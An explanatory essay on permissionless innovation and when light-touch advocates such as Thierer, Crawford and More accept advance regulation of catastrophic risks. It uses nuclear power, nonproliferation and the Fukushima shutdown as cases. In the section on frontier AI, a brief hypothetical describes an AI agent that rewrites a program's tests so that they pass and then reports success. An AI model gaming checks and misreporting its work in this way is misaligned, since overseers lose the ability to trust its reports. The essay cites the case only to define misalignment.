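# Catastrophic-risk exceptions in the case for permissionless innovation

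## What is permissionless innovation, and why does catastrophe pose a problem for it?

Permissionless innovation is the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technology, and that anyone who wants to stop an experiment must first show why. Its supporters would rather deal with harm after it appears than make inventors ask for approval in advance. Its best-known supporter is Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who wrote a book on the idea while at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He now works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

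Catastrophe is the hard case for permissionless innovation. A carmaker can recall a faulty car and a court can award damages to the injured driver, but neither remedy helps much after a catastrophe has killed a large share of the population. Most supporters accept this and make exceptions for weapons of mass destruction, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Whether the most capable AI systems belong on that list is much less settled.

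### The default and the burden of proof

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) framed the dispute as whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they build and release something new. He thinks they should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm, and that other problems should be handled as they arise. He wrote on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, that he did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" and could not find out who did. People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who remarked that forgiveness is easier to get than permission.

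The rival view is the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Thierer defines it more strictly, as requiring makers to prove that they will cause no harm at all, but he concedes that the principle has many versions. San Francisco wrote a milder one into law in 2003. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the city may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. Someone still has to identify a serious threat, and makers don't have to prove that their technology is harmless. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, attack even this version, because it lets officials regulate without comparing the health benefits of a regulation with the harms to health it causes.

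Supporters of permissionless innovation and supporters of precaution can easily agree when the evidence is good. When it is poor, they reach different verdicts because they place the burden of proof on different people. Suppose a firm has built a delivery drone and there is no reliable data on how often it crashes. A permissionless default lets the drone fly until a critic makes a strong case against it, while a precautionary default keeps it grounded until the firm makes a strong case for it.

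Both sides, then, accept that some rules are justified. The revised edition of Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) describes the idea as an aspiration, not an absolutist position, and adds a section on when to regulate in advance because readers of the first edition kept asking. That section supports doing so when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Thierer repeats these conditions almost word for word in a later interview, the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the same position, leaving room for precaution, testing, certification and some regulation. It accepts restrictions on drones directly above airport runways but objects to the near-total ban on commercial drones then in force.

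Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs, through licences, bans and required tests. The standard example is the approval a drugmaker needs from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ex post correction comes after harm occurs, through lawsuits, prosecution, recalls or new rules. For internet-connected household devices, for example, Thierer would rely on privacy suits, product-defect suits and Federal Trade Commission action against companies that break their promises to customers.

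His main complaint about ex ante rules is that it is hard to see what they prevent. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, was illegal. The government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and much else followed. Nobody in 1982 could have listed what the ban was holding back. The example is a good one, but it favors his case because when a website fails, its investors lose money and its users go elsewhere.

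### Learning safety from failure

A ban deprives people of services. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the bolder claim that forbidding risky trials also reduces safety. He argued this most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Thierer said that book inspired his own in a comment on Jason Crawford's essay *Towards a philosophy of safety*.

Wildavsky had worked out the core of the argument nine years earlier, in a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) complained that opponents of nuclear power were replacing trial and error with a rule that allowed no trials without a guarantee against error. Nobody can give such a guarantee for something new, so the rule forbids everything new and would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are unreliable, but people find and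 fix the faults by using them, and the next generation gets a safer machine. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults stay hidden.

He added that standing still has its own dangers, since people keep dying of a disease while a possible cure waits for approval. Safety measures can also backfire. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, by Nichols and Wildavsky, gives the example of safety devices in a reactor, each of which interacts with the rest of the plant and sometimes creates a new hazard.

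From this Wildavsky drew a contrast between two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through a central authority. Resilience means building up the wealth, knowledge and organisation to cope with whatever goes wrong. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he argued that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, reports that Wildavsky still leans towards resilience if regulators can predict a danger but do not know what to do about it, or know what to do but cannot predict it.

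Short was impressed by Wildavsky's argument but not convinced. He pointed out that part of the long improvement in health came from governments monitoring the public for new hazards, which is a form of anticipation. He also thought Wildavsky said too little about fairness, since the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who chose the trial. Both objections have force, but they concern how much anticipation a society needs and do not refute the point that some safety knowledge comes only from use.

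### Three assumptions

Trial and error can make people safer only if society can survive the failures, notice them, and correct them. Another book from 1988, Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe*, discusses environmental cases where each of these conditions is in doubt.

Noticing harm can take decades. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. American industry was also using more than sixty thousand chemicals, too many for anyone to watch. Correction can fail too, because contaminated groundwater may need centuries to recover and an extinct species does not come back. And some mistakes may not be survivable, since some environmental policies amount to an experiment on the whole globe and its billions of people.

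The most important assumption here is that someone survives a mistake to learn from it. When a parachutist dies because a canopy failed, the other members of the club learn from the accident by examining the equipment and packing their own differently. But if every member jumps at once with a canopy packed in the same wrong way, nobody is left to learn.

Wildavsky's theory contains this limit. He argued that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail, as when firms go bankrupt and the economy adapts. He called this the rule of sacrifice. The rule requires that the whole outlive its parts and that the failures be independent, a condition that Short calls critical. A harm that reaches every part at once meets neither of these conditions.

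Repetition, which is a virtue in Wildavsky's account, then becomes a danger. If each trial carries a chance *p* of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the learner has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred trials. A learner who survives may have learned very little about the danger, having seen only successes.

Crawford, who founded the progress organisation Roots of Progress, made the same objection in reply to Thierer's recommendation of Wildavsky. He largely agreed with trial and error, but argued that with existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, there is no way to recover from a mistake. The worse the risk, he wrote, the more careful analysis has to come first. Wildavsky had conceded a similar point a decade before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) held that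 people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. The 1979 letter likewise allows for guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience.

Since even Wildavsky allowed an exception for catastrophe, the dispute is over how broad it should be, and his side has a serious argument for keeping it narrow. People can imagine far more disasters than have ever happened, so an exception for every imaginable catastrophe could leave nothing of the general rule. Wildavsky also thought that ordinary risk assessment already covers the worst cases, because it considers both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which is plenty to justify precautions without any special principle.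 But if an assessor treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other consideration, and anything with even a tiny chance of causing that loss would be forbidden.

The weak point in that reply is the probability. Short draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. New technologies mostly involve uncertainty. People usually turn uncertainty into risk by running trials and counting the failures, but they can't do that when a single failure could be final.

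Morone and Woodhouse suggest that the choice is less stark in practice. They expected to find that the United States had botched the regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere, but they found no catastrophes and a fairly intelligent, if patchy, process. Officials still learned by trial, but they kept the trials small enough to survive by limiting the damage an error could do, erring on the side of caution, and testing for dangers instead of waiting for experience to reveal them.

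### Who makes the case

"Light-touch advocate" here means anyone who argues for permissionless innovation or a closely related position. These advocates fall into roughly four groups. The oldest consists of libertarian and free-market institutes: R Street, Mercatus, the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Reason. Thierer is the central figure and has worked at three of them. Ronald Bailey has long covered science for Reason.

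Progress studies is younger. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, describe it as a social movement that grew out of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists. It includes Crawford's Roots of Progress and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank founded by Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp. Another group consists of investors and technologists, above all Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The last group is officials who favour deregulation, such as David Sacks, the investor President Trump picked to lead on AI and cryptocurrency policy, and Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025. Officials differ from the rest because an exception they accept can become law.

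These people speak only for themselves, and their views differ on subjects such as drug testing. The Reason article treats the FDA as a prime case of officials blocking useful products in the name of safety. Crawford acknowledges that trials slow new drugs down, but he counts better testing as part of pharmaceutical progress and wants society to become more proactive about danger as technology grows more powerful. There is also some friction between the groups. The subtitle of Crawford's exchange with Collier is a joke about hoping that Andreessen will not read it and polarise everyone again.

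### Frontier AI, misuse and misalignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their generality makes them awkward to regulate, because licensing a frontier model affects everyone who uses it to write software, translate a letter or study chemistry, whereas licensing uranium enrichment affects a handful of companies.

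People who worry that such a model could contribute to a catastrophe usually have either misuse or misalignment in mind. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. For example, someone might use a model to plan how to poison a city's water supply. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests and report success. This would be a nuisance in a small program but much more serious in a system that ran a power grid.

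The dangers can overlap, as when a criminal sets an agent loose and it does damage the criminal never wanted. But ex post correction works differently for each. Police can look for a poisoner, and the fear of prison may deter others. When a model goes wrong by itself, there may be no one who meant harm, and even its developer may not have expected the failure.

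## Under what conditions do light-touch advocates accept regulation in advance?

The fullest answer is in "When Does Precaution Make Sense?", a section of about six pages in the 2016 edition of *Permissionless Innovation*. Thierer argues that officials have to weigh the often thin evidence about a technology and then decide whether unrestricted use could be so catastrophic that trial and error must stop. He mentions uranium and bazookas, which governments already restrict, but discusses neither. For everything else, he offers a table that pairs each of his five conditions with its opposite.

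| | Precaution might make sense | Precaution generally doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Kind | Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Timing | Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Reversibility | Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Scale | Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer gives no examples for the rows, but his book contains many harms that belong on the right-hand side. The 2014 edition quotes the writer Lenore Skenazy's estimate that any one American child has a 0.00007 per cent chance of being kidnapped and killed by a stranger, so the panic about predators on social networks concerned a highly improbable harm. Liver damage from a drug that had already injured half the patients in its first trial would be highly probable. A broken leg is a tangible harm, unlike the sense that a new gadget is "creepy".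 A chlorine leak kills within minutes, whereas any damage the internet does to people's concentration would build up over years. In the 1990s privacy advocates wanted telephone companies to hide callers' numbers by default. A regulator could have changed a wrong default later, but nobody can reverse a death. On scale, a burst dam that drowns a city is a catastrophe, unlike a phone ringing in a cinema.

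The conditions of irreversibility and scale identify harms that cannot be repaired afterward. The other three conditions mostly exclude speculative harms. Thierer borrows the term "anti-catastrophe principle" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the resulting rule, which he wants to confine to the clearest worst cases.

The 2014 edition has neither the section nor the table, only a passing remark in a discussion of online privacy. Thierer wrote there that American law has sometimes dropped its presumption in favour of innovation when the possible harm was extreme and directly threatened people's physical well-being. He called such cases extremely rare and said that most were health and safety measures. He was describing existing law, whereas two years later he was advising governments on what the law should be.

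### Further hurdles

Even when the conditions are met, Thierer wants officials to work through several more steps before they adopt a rule. These steps are older than the conditions. His 2013 law review article on "technopanics", his word for public panics about new technology, ends with a similar sequence.

Officials begin with a benefit-cost analysis modeled on the procedure of the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules from many federal agencies. An agency must explain why it needs a rule and set out a range of options that includes doing nothing. It must consider substitutes, such as state law, private lawsuits and voluntary action by industry, and estimate the benefits and costs of each, in numbers where possible. Thierer complains that agencies often take these duties lightly and that the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications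 Commission don't have to perform them.

Officials must also ask whether they can feasibly control the technology. Money and staff are limited, and technology is becoming harder and more expensive to control, so a rule that would be worth having if everyone obeyed it may not be worth the cost of enforcing it.

The remedy may also bring its own dangers. Thierer quotes Sunstein's warning against averting one catastrophe by steps that create another. In a 2019 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer gives the example of Golden Rice, a crop that scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, which helps prevent vitamin A deficiency. Activists and regulators delayed it because they feared genetic modification, and people who might have eaten it went without.

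Even when a danger calls for some response, Thierer wants officials to try alternatives to regulation first, and he expects that the best course will often be to do nothing and trust people to adapt. This advice fits badly with his conditions for regulating in advance. If a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and voluntary measures fail to prevent it, it will be too late to regulate. Thierer could answer that officials would go through the whole procedure quickly for such a harm, which is plausible for a vial of smallpox. But then the procedure matters mainly for harms that meet only some of the conditions, and he gives no guidance on how far a harm can fall short of them and still justify regulating in advance.

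In 2014 Thierer also proposed that every new technology law should lapse after eighteen months to two years unless lawmakers renewed it, and he kept the idea in the second edition. He had fast-moving information technology in mind. The same rule would be poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe, because controls on uranium would lapse whenever Congress was too deadlocked to renew them.

In the 2016 section, Thierer accepts some precaution that the table doesn't cover. He objects to precaution that governments impose on everyone, but thinks the same steps may be far wiser when families, firms or other organisations take them for themselves. He also treats genetic experimentation and human cloning as a special case, because they could alter what it means to be human. He finds "policy prudence" easier to defend here, though he mostly raises questions, such as whether parents should be free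 to select their children's traits, and doesn't propose a rule. A threat to human nature is hard to describe as tangible or immediate, so he must have a reason for caution that isn't in the table.

### Bans and approvals

In his 2019 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer clarified an earlier essay on how many lives had been lost because of the precautionary principle. Some readers had taken the essay as a rejection of all regulation in advance, but he said it was mainly about "hard" precaution, which bans a technology outright. "Soft" precaution makes developers get a permit, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft and the FDA with drugs. A permit system delays experiments but can still allow them, whereas a ban ends them all.

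Thierer therefore accepts outright bans when someone can show that a risk meets all five conditions, and he finds permits somewhat easier to justify. He wrote that large aircraft and pharmaceuticals obviously deserve greater scrutiny because the results could be catastrophic without some initial oversight.

Accepting that new airliners may need approval is a substantial concession, because Thierer's 2014 ranking of responses to risk put licences and permits next to bans at the precautionary end of the scale, with education and adaptation at the other end. A new airliner does not come close to meeting the five conditions, since a crash is improbable and even a terrible one kills hundreds of people, not millions. If airliners may still need approval, the five conditions cannot be the minimum for every kind of ex ante regulation, though they may still be the minimum for a ban.

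He qualifies the concession by pointing out that slow approvals also lead to deaths, and that nobody can tell in advance exactly how many. He accepts drug approval without endorsing everything the FDA does. In the 2016 edition, he objects to the agency's 2013 order that stopped 23andMe from marketing health information with its $99 genetic test.

The post also names genetic editing as a candidate for early controls, and here Thierer is less vague than he was in 2016. He expects preemptive controls to be necessary "in many circumstances", whereas in 2014 he limited them to extremely rare cases. But he thinks existential risks are far rarer than some people suggest, and he rejects a ban on all new AI for that reason.

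### Where soft law runs out

By 2019, Thierer's main interest was soft law, which includes informal arrangements such as agency guidance, industry codes and agreed best practices. People can revise these quickly, but governments cannot enforce them as they would a statute. He was preparing to argue that soft law would often be appropriate even for dangers that people call existential.

A year later, in a Technology Liberation Front post introducing a chapter of his 2020 book, he wrote that in some instances soft law "simply will not cut it". He argued that some existential threats may be real enough, given their scope, severity and probability, that governments will need hard law, meaning binding rules. But he expects hard law to run into many of the same problems that made officials turn to soft law.

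Thierer defines existential risk narrowly, as a risk that bears directly on humanity's ability to survive. That excludes social media's threat to privacy, however serious. He worries that if officials hear that every new technology could end the world, they will have no way of deciding where to spend scarce resources. His examples are looser than his definition, because he lists chemical weapons beside nuclear ones, and it is hard to see how chemical weapons could wipe out humanity. In the chapter, he discusses killer robots, genetic editing and rogue actors, and asks what can be learned from earlier efforts to enforce limits on chemical and nuclear weapons. He says this discussion only scratches the surface.

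### All five conditions, or a matter of weight?

It matters a lot in practice whether a harm must meet all five conditions or whether each one just strengthens the case for precaution. A chemical plant beside a city might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a leak that kills 100,000 people. The harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but highly improbable in any given year. If precaution requires all five conditions, the government has to leave the plant alone until something goes wrong. If each condition just strengthens the case, an expected loss of 100 lives a year is a strong argument for licensing and inspection.

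Thierer's own wording does not settle the matter, because it changes from one text to the next.

| Text | Conditions named | What they would support |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 edition | Extreme, and a direct threat to physical well-being | An exception that American law has sometimes made |
| 2016 edition, main text | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | "At least a light version" of precaution |
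| 2016 edition, table | The same four, plus highly probable | Precaution, which "might" make sense |
| 2016 edition, later in the section | Immediate, irreversible *or* catastrophic | Concern among policymakers |
| 2019 post | All five, joined by "and", with catastrophe only potential | Outright bans |
| 2020 post | Scope, severity and probability | Hard law |
| R Street interview | All five, joined by "and" | "Higher grounds" for some variant of precaution |

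The word "and" in the 2019 and interview versions favours the strict reading, but most of the other evidence suggests that the conditions are factors to be weighed. In 2016 Thierer wrote only that precaution might make sense, left probability out of his main sentence, and a few pages later joined the conditions with "or". His examples are also too mild for the strict reading. One is a bazooka, which can kill a roomful of people but not a city. In *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, Jared Meyer's interview with him about the book, his example of a compelling case for restriction was a new drug with dangerous side effects, which is serious for patients but not a catastrophe for society. Reason summarised his position with only three conditions: irreversible, immediate and catastrophic.

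The most sensible way to reconcile these statements is to apply the 2019 distinction between bans and permits. Thierer would then require all five conditions before a government prohibits a technology, but accept a permit system on weaker grounds. The chemical plant would need a licence, but officials could not forbid it. The uranium and bazooka examples are also less awkward on this reading, because he speaks of governments restricting possession, and a restriction can be a licence requirement.

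The interview with the R Street Institute complicates this a little, because there Thierer attaches all five conditions to any variant of the precautionary principle, including a permit system. Taken literally, that would rule out advance approval for most drugs. But he was speaking off the cuff, and "higher grounds" implies a matter of degree. A harm that meets every condition gives a government stronger reasons to act, but a harm that misses one can still give it some. He also distinguishes in the interview between genuinely harmful technologies, such as weaponised robots, and tools that merely introduce new risks. The table doesn't make this distinction, because its conditions describe harms rather than kinds of technology.

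### Crawford on acting before the accident

Jason Crawford told Thierer that nobody recovers from an existential mistake. He relied only on the harm's irreversibility and scale, and did not require it to be probable or immediate. He gives his reasons in the essay they were discussing, *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety*.

People have mostly improved safety by reacting to accidents, and Crawford wants them to anticipate more. He reasons that as life becomes safer, it makes sense to tolerate less risk of every kind, including the risk from new inventions. His other reason is that technology is growing more powerful. Nuclear weapons made total war far more dangerous, and he fears that engineered pandemics or rogue AI could be worse.

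Crawford acknowledges that dangers are hard to foresee. People can't see or feel X-rays, and at first nobody guessed that they might cause injury. Correct warnings can also go unheeded. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's antibiotic effect, predicted that bacteria would become resistant, but doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway. So Crawford puts much of the responsibility on the scientists closest to the work. He cites Kevin Esvelt, who came up with the idea of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. Esvelt thought through how someone might misuse the idea before telling even his senior colleague George Church.

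Crawford opposes bans on broad areas of research but accepts narrow or temporary ones. A narrow ban might cover particular experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. His model for a temporary ban is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out safety procedures for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

At the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, nobody could show that recombinant DNA would probably cause a disaster, let alone an immediate one. A government would therefore have had no grounds for a ban under Thierer's 2019 standard, whereas Crawford would support a temporary halt until the safety procedures were ready. The two might not have disagreed in practice, because the biologists restrained themselves and Thierer does not object to voluntary precaution. But if a few laboratories had refused to join, they would have had to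 disagree about whether the government should stop those laboratories.

Some readers of Crawford's draft criticized it from a position closer to Thierer's. Crawford had written that there is no reason to stop reducing dangers such as car accidents and pandemics while any risk remains. One commenter replied that safety has diminishing returns, and that people who think every little bit helps end up with nonsensical regulation and needless costs. The objection is fair, and Crawford's revised version discusses trade-offs. It also discusses sequencing, or choosing the order in which technologies arrive, such as developing broad antiviral drugs before better methods of altering viruses. Thierer's test doesn't cover sequencing, since it addresses whether to restrict a technology, not what should exist before it.

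Crawford has since made this view of safety part of a larger philosophy in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he finished publishing online in 2025. One chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, describes accidents, pollution and other dangers as inseparable from the benefits of progress. It recommends "solutionism", which means fully accepting such problems and setting out to solve them. Crawford evidently does not favor approval agencies, since he calls in the title of another essay for going "beyond the review-and-approval paradigm". He wants more foresight than Thierer does, but he may have less faith that permits can provide it.

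### More's Proactionary Principle

A decade before Thierer drew up his table, the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a replacement for the precautionary principle. More chaired the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he credits a 2004 summit whose keynote participants included Ronald Bailey of Reason and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thierer uses "proactionary principle" and "permissionless innovation" for the same default in a draft on AI policy, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022).

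Thierer and More place the burden of proof on the same side but handle exceptions differently. Under the July version of More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), officials may consider a restriction only if the potential harm is significant in both probability and severity. If the activity also has benefits, they discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. Any restriction must be proportionate to the probable effects. Officials consider immediacy and irreversibility only afterwards, when choosing among measures, and should then address immediate threats before distant ones and lasting damage before temporary damage.

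More therefore sets only two conditions to Thierer's five, and both are easier to meet. Suppose a solvent is seeping into a town's drinking water and will probably give several thousand people a treatable kidney disease twenty years from now. The harm is distant, partly reversible and well short of catastrophic, so three of Thierer's five conditions count against precaution. More could support a proportionate limit on the solvent. He could also accept having no limit, because he prefers compensation and repair to prohibition when an activity does both good and harm. In that case, the manufacturer would pay for the damage and clean the water.

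More tells officials to deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and he makes no separate provision for a disaster that nobody would survive, which makes him less helpful on rare catastrophes. The chemical plant's one-in-a-thousand risk might not even count as having significant probability. His November 2005 revision adds that people should make their own trade-offs where feasible, but an individual cannot opt out of a pandemic. He is more careful than Thierer about ending restrictions. He wants decision makers to review each restriction at a set date, and the restriction doesn't lapse if they fail to agree.

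More also doubted that regulation could stop the worst abuses. Speaking about nanotechnology, More (2006) pointed out that no terrorist would submit a weapon to the FDA for review or show it to the United Nations. He is right about approval systems, which depend on developers to come forward. His argument is weaker against controls on materials. A government that licenses uranium can supervise the mines and processing plants, whose owners have reason to comply because they want to stay in business. This makes uranium harder for a bomb maker to get, even if he never applies for approval.

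## Can one support nuclear nonproliferation and oppose strict regulation of nuclear power?

Thierer regularly cites uranium as a material that governments are right to control in advance, but his leading example of an industry ruined by precaution is nuclear power, which runs on uranium. He took both positions in his 2019 Technology Liberation Front post, where he cited Japan's decision to give up nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident as an example of harmful precaution.

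The two positions are compatible if the rules that prevent a meltdown are separate from the rules that keep reactor fuel out of bombs. They are largely separate for most reactors operating today. That separation is harder to maintain for newer designs, because many of them need fuel much closer to weapons material.

### What the advocates have written

The fullest passage on nuclear treaties is in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), which treats them as a precedent for international limits on dangerous technology. Thierer describes how governments agreed after the Second World War to limit the possession and enrichment of uranium and the building and trafficking of nuclear weapons. Under the main agreement, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the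 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear sites. Thierer reports that the number of warheads fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 in 2023, and he credits the international effort with the drop.

The number of warheads has kept falling slowly, to 12,241 in January 2025 according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But this decline is weak evidence for nonproliferation, because almost all of it came from the United States and Russia dismantling Cold War stockpiles, whereas the treaty's main purpose is to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A better measure is the number of countries that have them, which is nine. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five by the 1970s.

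Thierer was also cautious about the cause, writing that nobody can tell how much of the success came from treaties and how much from the enormous cost of making a weapon. Later in the study he was openly sceptical that governments can enforce nonproliferation everywhere. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and in early 2023 the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya. He still supports the goal, and his doubts about enforcement don't amount to wanting to repeal the controls.

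Thierer has no such mixed feelings about reactors. In his interview with the R Street Institute, he called nuclear power "the ultimate example" of overregulation and said that precaution had essentially put it out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since the United States still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from reactors. But American utilities have brought only three new ones into service this century.

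His 2023 study also quotes the scientist J. Storrs Hall, who wrote in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall blames excessive regulation for the failure to switch to nuclear energy, and that failure for the slow economic growth of the past fifty years.

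A learning curve describes how the cost of a product falls as an industry makes more of it. According to the economist Cochrane (2021), costs usually fall by a constant percentage, typically 10 to 25 per cent, each time production doubles. After three doublings, the eighth reactor would cost between 42 and 73 per cent as much as the first. American reactors seemed to be following such a curve in the 1950s and 1960s. If regulation then stopped reactors from being built, it also kept the industry from learning how to build them more cheaply, as Wildavsky feared.

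Some free-market advocates dispute this history. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) calls nuclear power a "government-enabled industry". AIER (2026) points out that in the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold reactors with performance guarantees, lost money on them and ended the offer. If manufacturers were selling below cost, some of the apparent learning was only a discount. AIER also argues that subsidies encouraged companies to try too many designs and increase plant size too quickly, which contributed to the failures of the 1970s.

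Another common explanation is that American utilities never settled on a standard reactor. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research centre in California, thinks people overrate this explanation. The institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* notes that standard designs have worked in France, South Korea and China, where central authorities own both the electricity system and the nuclear industry. American utilities could not easily have copied those countries. Large reactors may also just be difficult to build. Seliger (2020) makes a similar objection to Hall's account of aviation in a review of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, arguing that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when people do it wrong.

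Regulation probably explains part of the rise in costs, but the case that it "clobbered" nuclear power is weaker than Thierer's use of the quotation implies. Even if safety rules had little effect on cost, he could consistently think them too strict while supporting controls on weapons.

### Accidents and diversion

Someone who holds both positions can reply that reactor safety rules and nonproliferation rules deal with different dangers. Safety rules are meant to prevent accidents, so a regulator might ask whether the pumps would keep cooling the reactor core if the plant lost power. Nonproliferation rules are meant to prevent diversion, in which a government or a thief takes nuclear material from civilian use and puts it into a weapon. An inspector might check the number of fuel assemblies in a storage pool against the plant's records. Approving a cheaper pump doesn't help anyone build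 a bomb, so a government can relax its safety rules and keep its nonproliferation rules.

The dangers also differ in size. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so even a severe reactor accident is not a nuclear explosion. Such an accident can contaminate a region and force tens of thousands of people from their homes, but a nuclear bomb dropped on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands in a day and start a war that killed many more. Thierer's five-condition test therefore gives much stronger grounds for restricting weapons material than for restricting reactors.

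Incentives and the chance to learn from small failures also support treating nuclear power and proliferation differently. A company that owns a reactor worth billions of dollars wants to avoid wrecking it, and engineers can learn from minor faults that hurt nobody, such as a stuck valve. A person who wants to destroy a city has no such interest in safety, and nobody would propose allowing uranium theft in order to learn from it.

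As Thierer notes, governments created the nonproliferation treaty both to advance the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to limit the dangerous ones. The IAEA's statutory purpose is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't fully address accidents. Light-touch advocates usually want lawsuits to replace much of the permit system. But the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limited lawsuits over nuclear accidents by capping the compensation that the industry must pay. AIER considers the cap instrumental in creating the industry. An owner who will never pay the full cost of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Advocates who want to loosen safety rules should therefore say whether they would also lift the cap, and whether anyone would still build reactors if they did.

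The two sets of rules also overlap on plant security. Guards and fences keep out both thieves and saboteurs who might cause a meltdown. If a regulator lets a small reactor operate with fewer guards because an accident there would be mild, the fuel becomes easier to steal. How much that matters depends on the type of fuel.

### Deaths after the Fukushima shutdown

The best evidence for Thierer's Japanese example comes from a study of electricity prices. Japan had stopped producing nuclear power within 14 months of the accident. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) asked how many people died because the replacement electricity cost more.

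The researchers first measured how much electricity prices rose as utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel. The rise was around 10 per cent in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and up to 40 per cent in regions that had depended on it. Each region's increase depended on its earlier mix of power stations rather than on changes in household demand, so the researchers could treat it as a kind of natural experiment. They then compared each month's electricity use with that of the same month a year earlier and found that people cut back one to two months after a price rise, most of all in winter. Finally, they found that extreme cold killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, presumably because people heated their homes less.

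They estimate that the shutdown caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. For the accident, they counted no deaths directly attributable to radiation, a projected 130 in the long run, and 1,232 from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. That is slightly more than their estimate for the cities, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extrapolating to the rest of the country. Scaling up by population gives about 4,600 deaths. The true number could be higher if people outside the big cities are older and live in colder houses, or lower if more of them heat with kerosene.

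Neidell and colleagues made the comparison without this qualification in the abstract of their 2019 working paper. The 2021 version in the *Journal of Health Economics* has a more neutral title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, and its abstract drops the comparison.

After the earthquake, the government also appealed to the public to save electricity. If people responded most in the regions where prices rose most, the estimate would include some deaths caused by the appeal rather than by prices. But it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution, because it covers only deaths from cold.

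More fundamentally, the shutdown's death toll should be compared with the deaths it might have prevented in future accidents, since it could not have saved anyone from an accident that had already happened. By the national estimate of 4,600 deaths, closing the reactors would have been worthwhile only if it prevented more than three further accidents as deadly as Fukushima within four years. That is very hard to believe, so this version of the argument still favours Thierer. Even counting only the deaths in the cities, the shutdown would have needed to prevent about one such accident.

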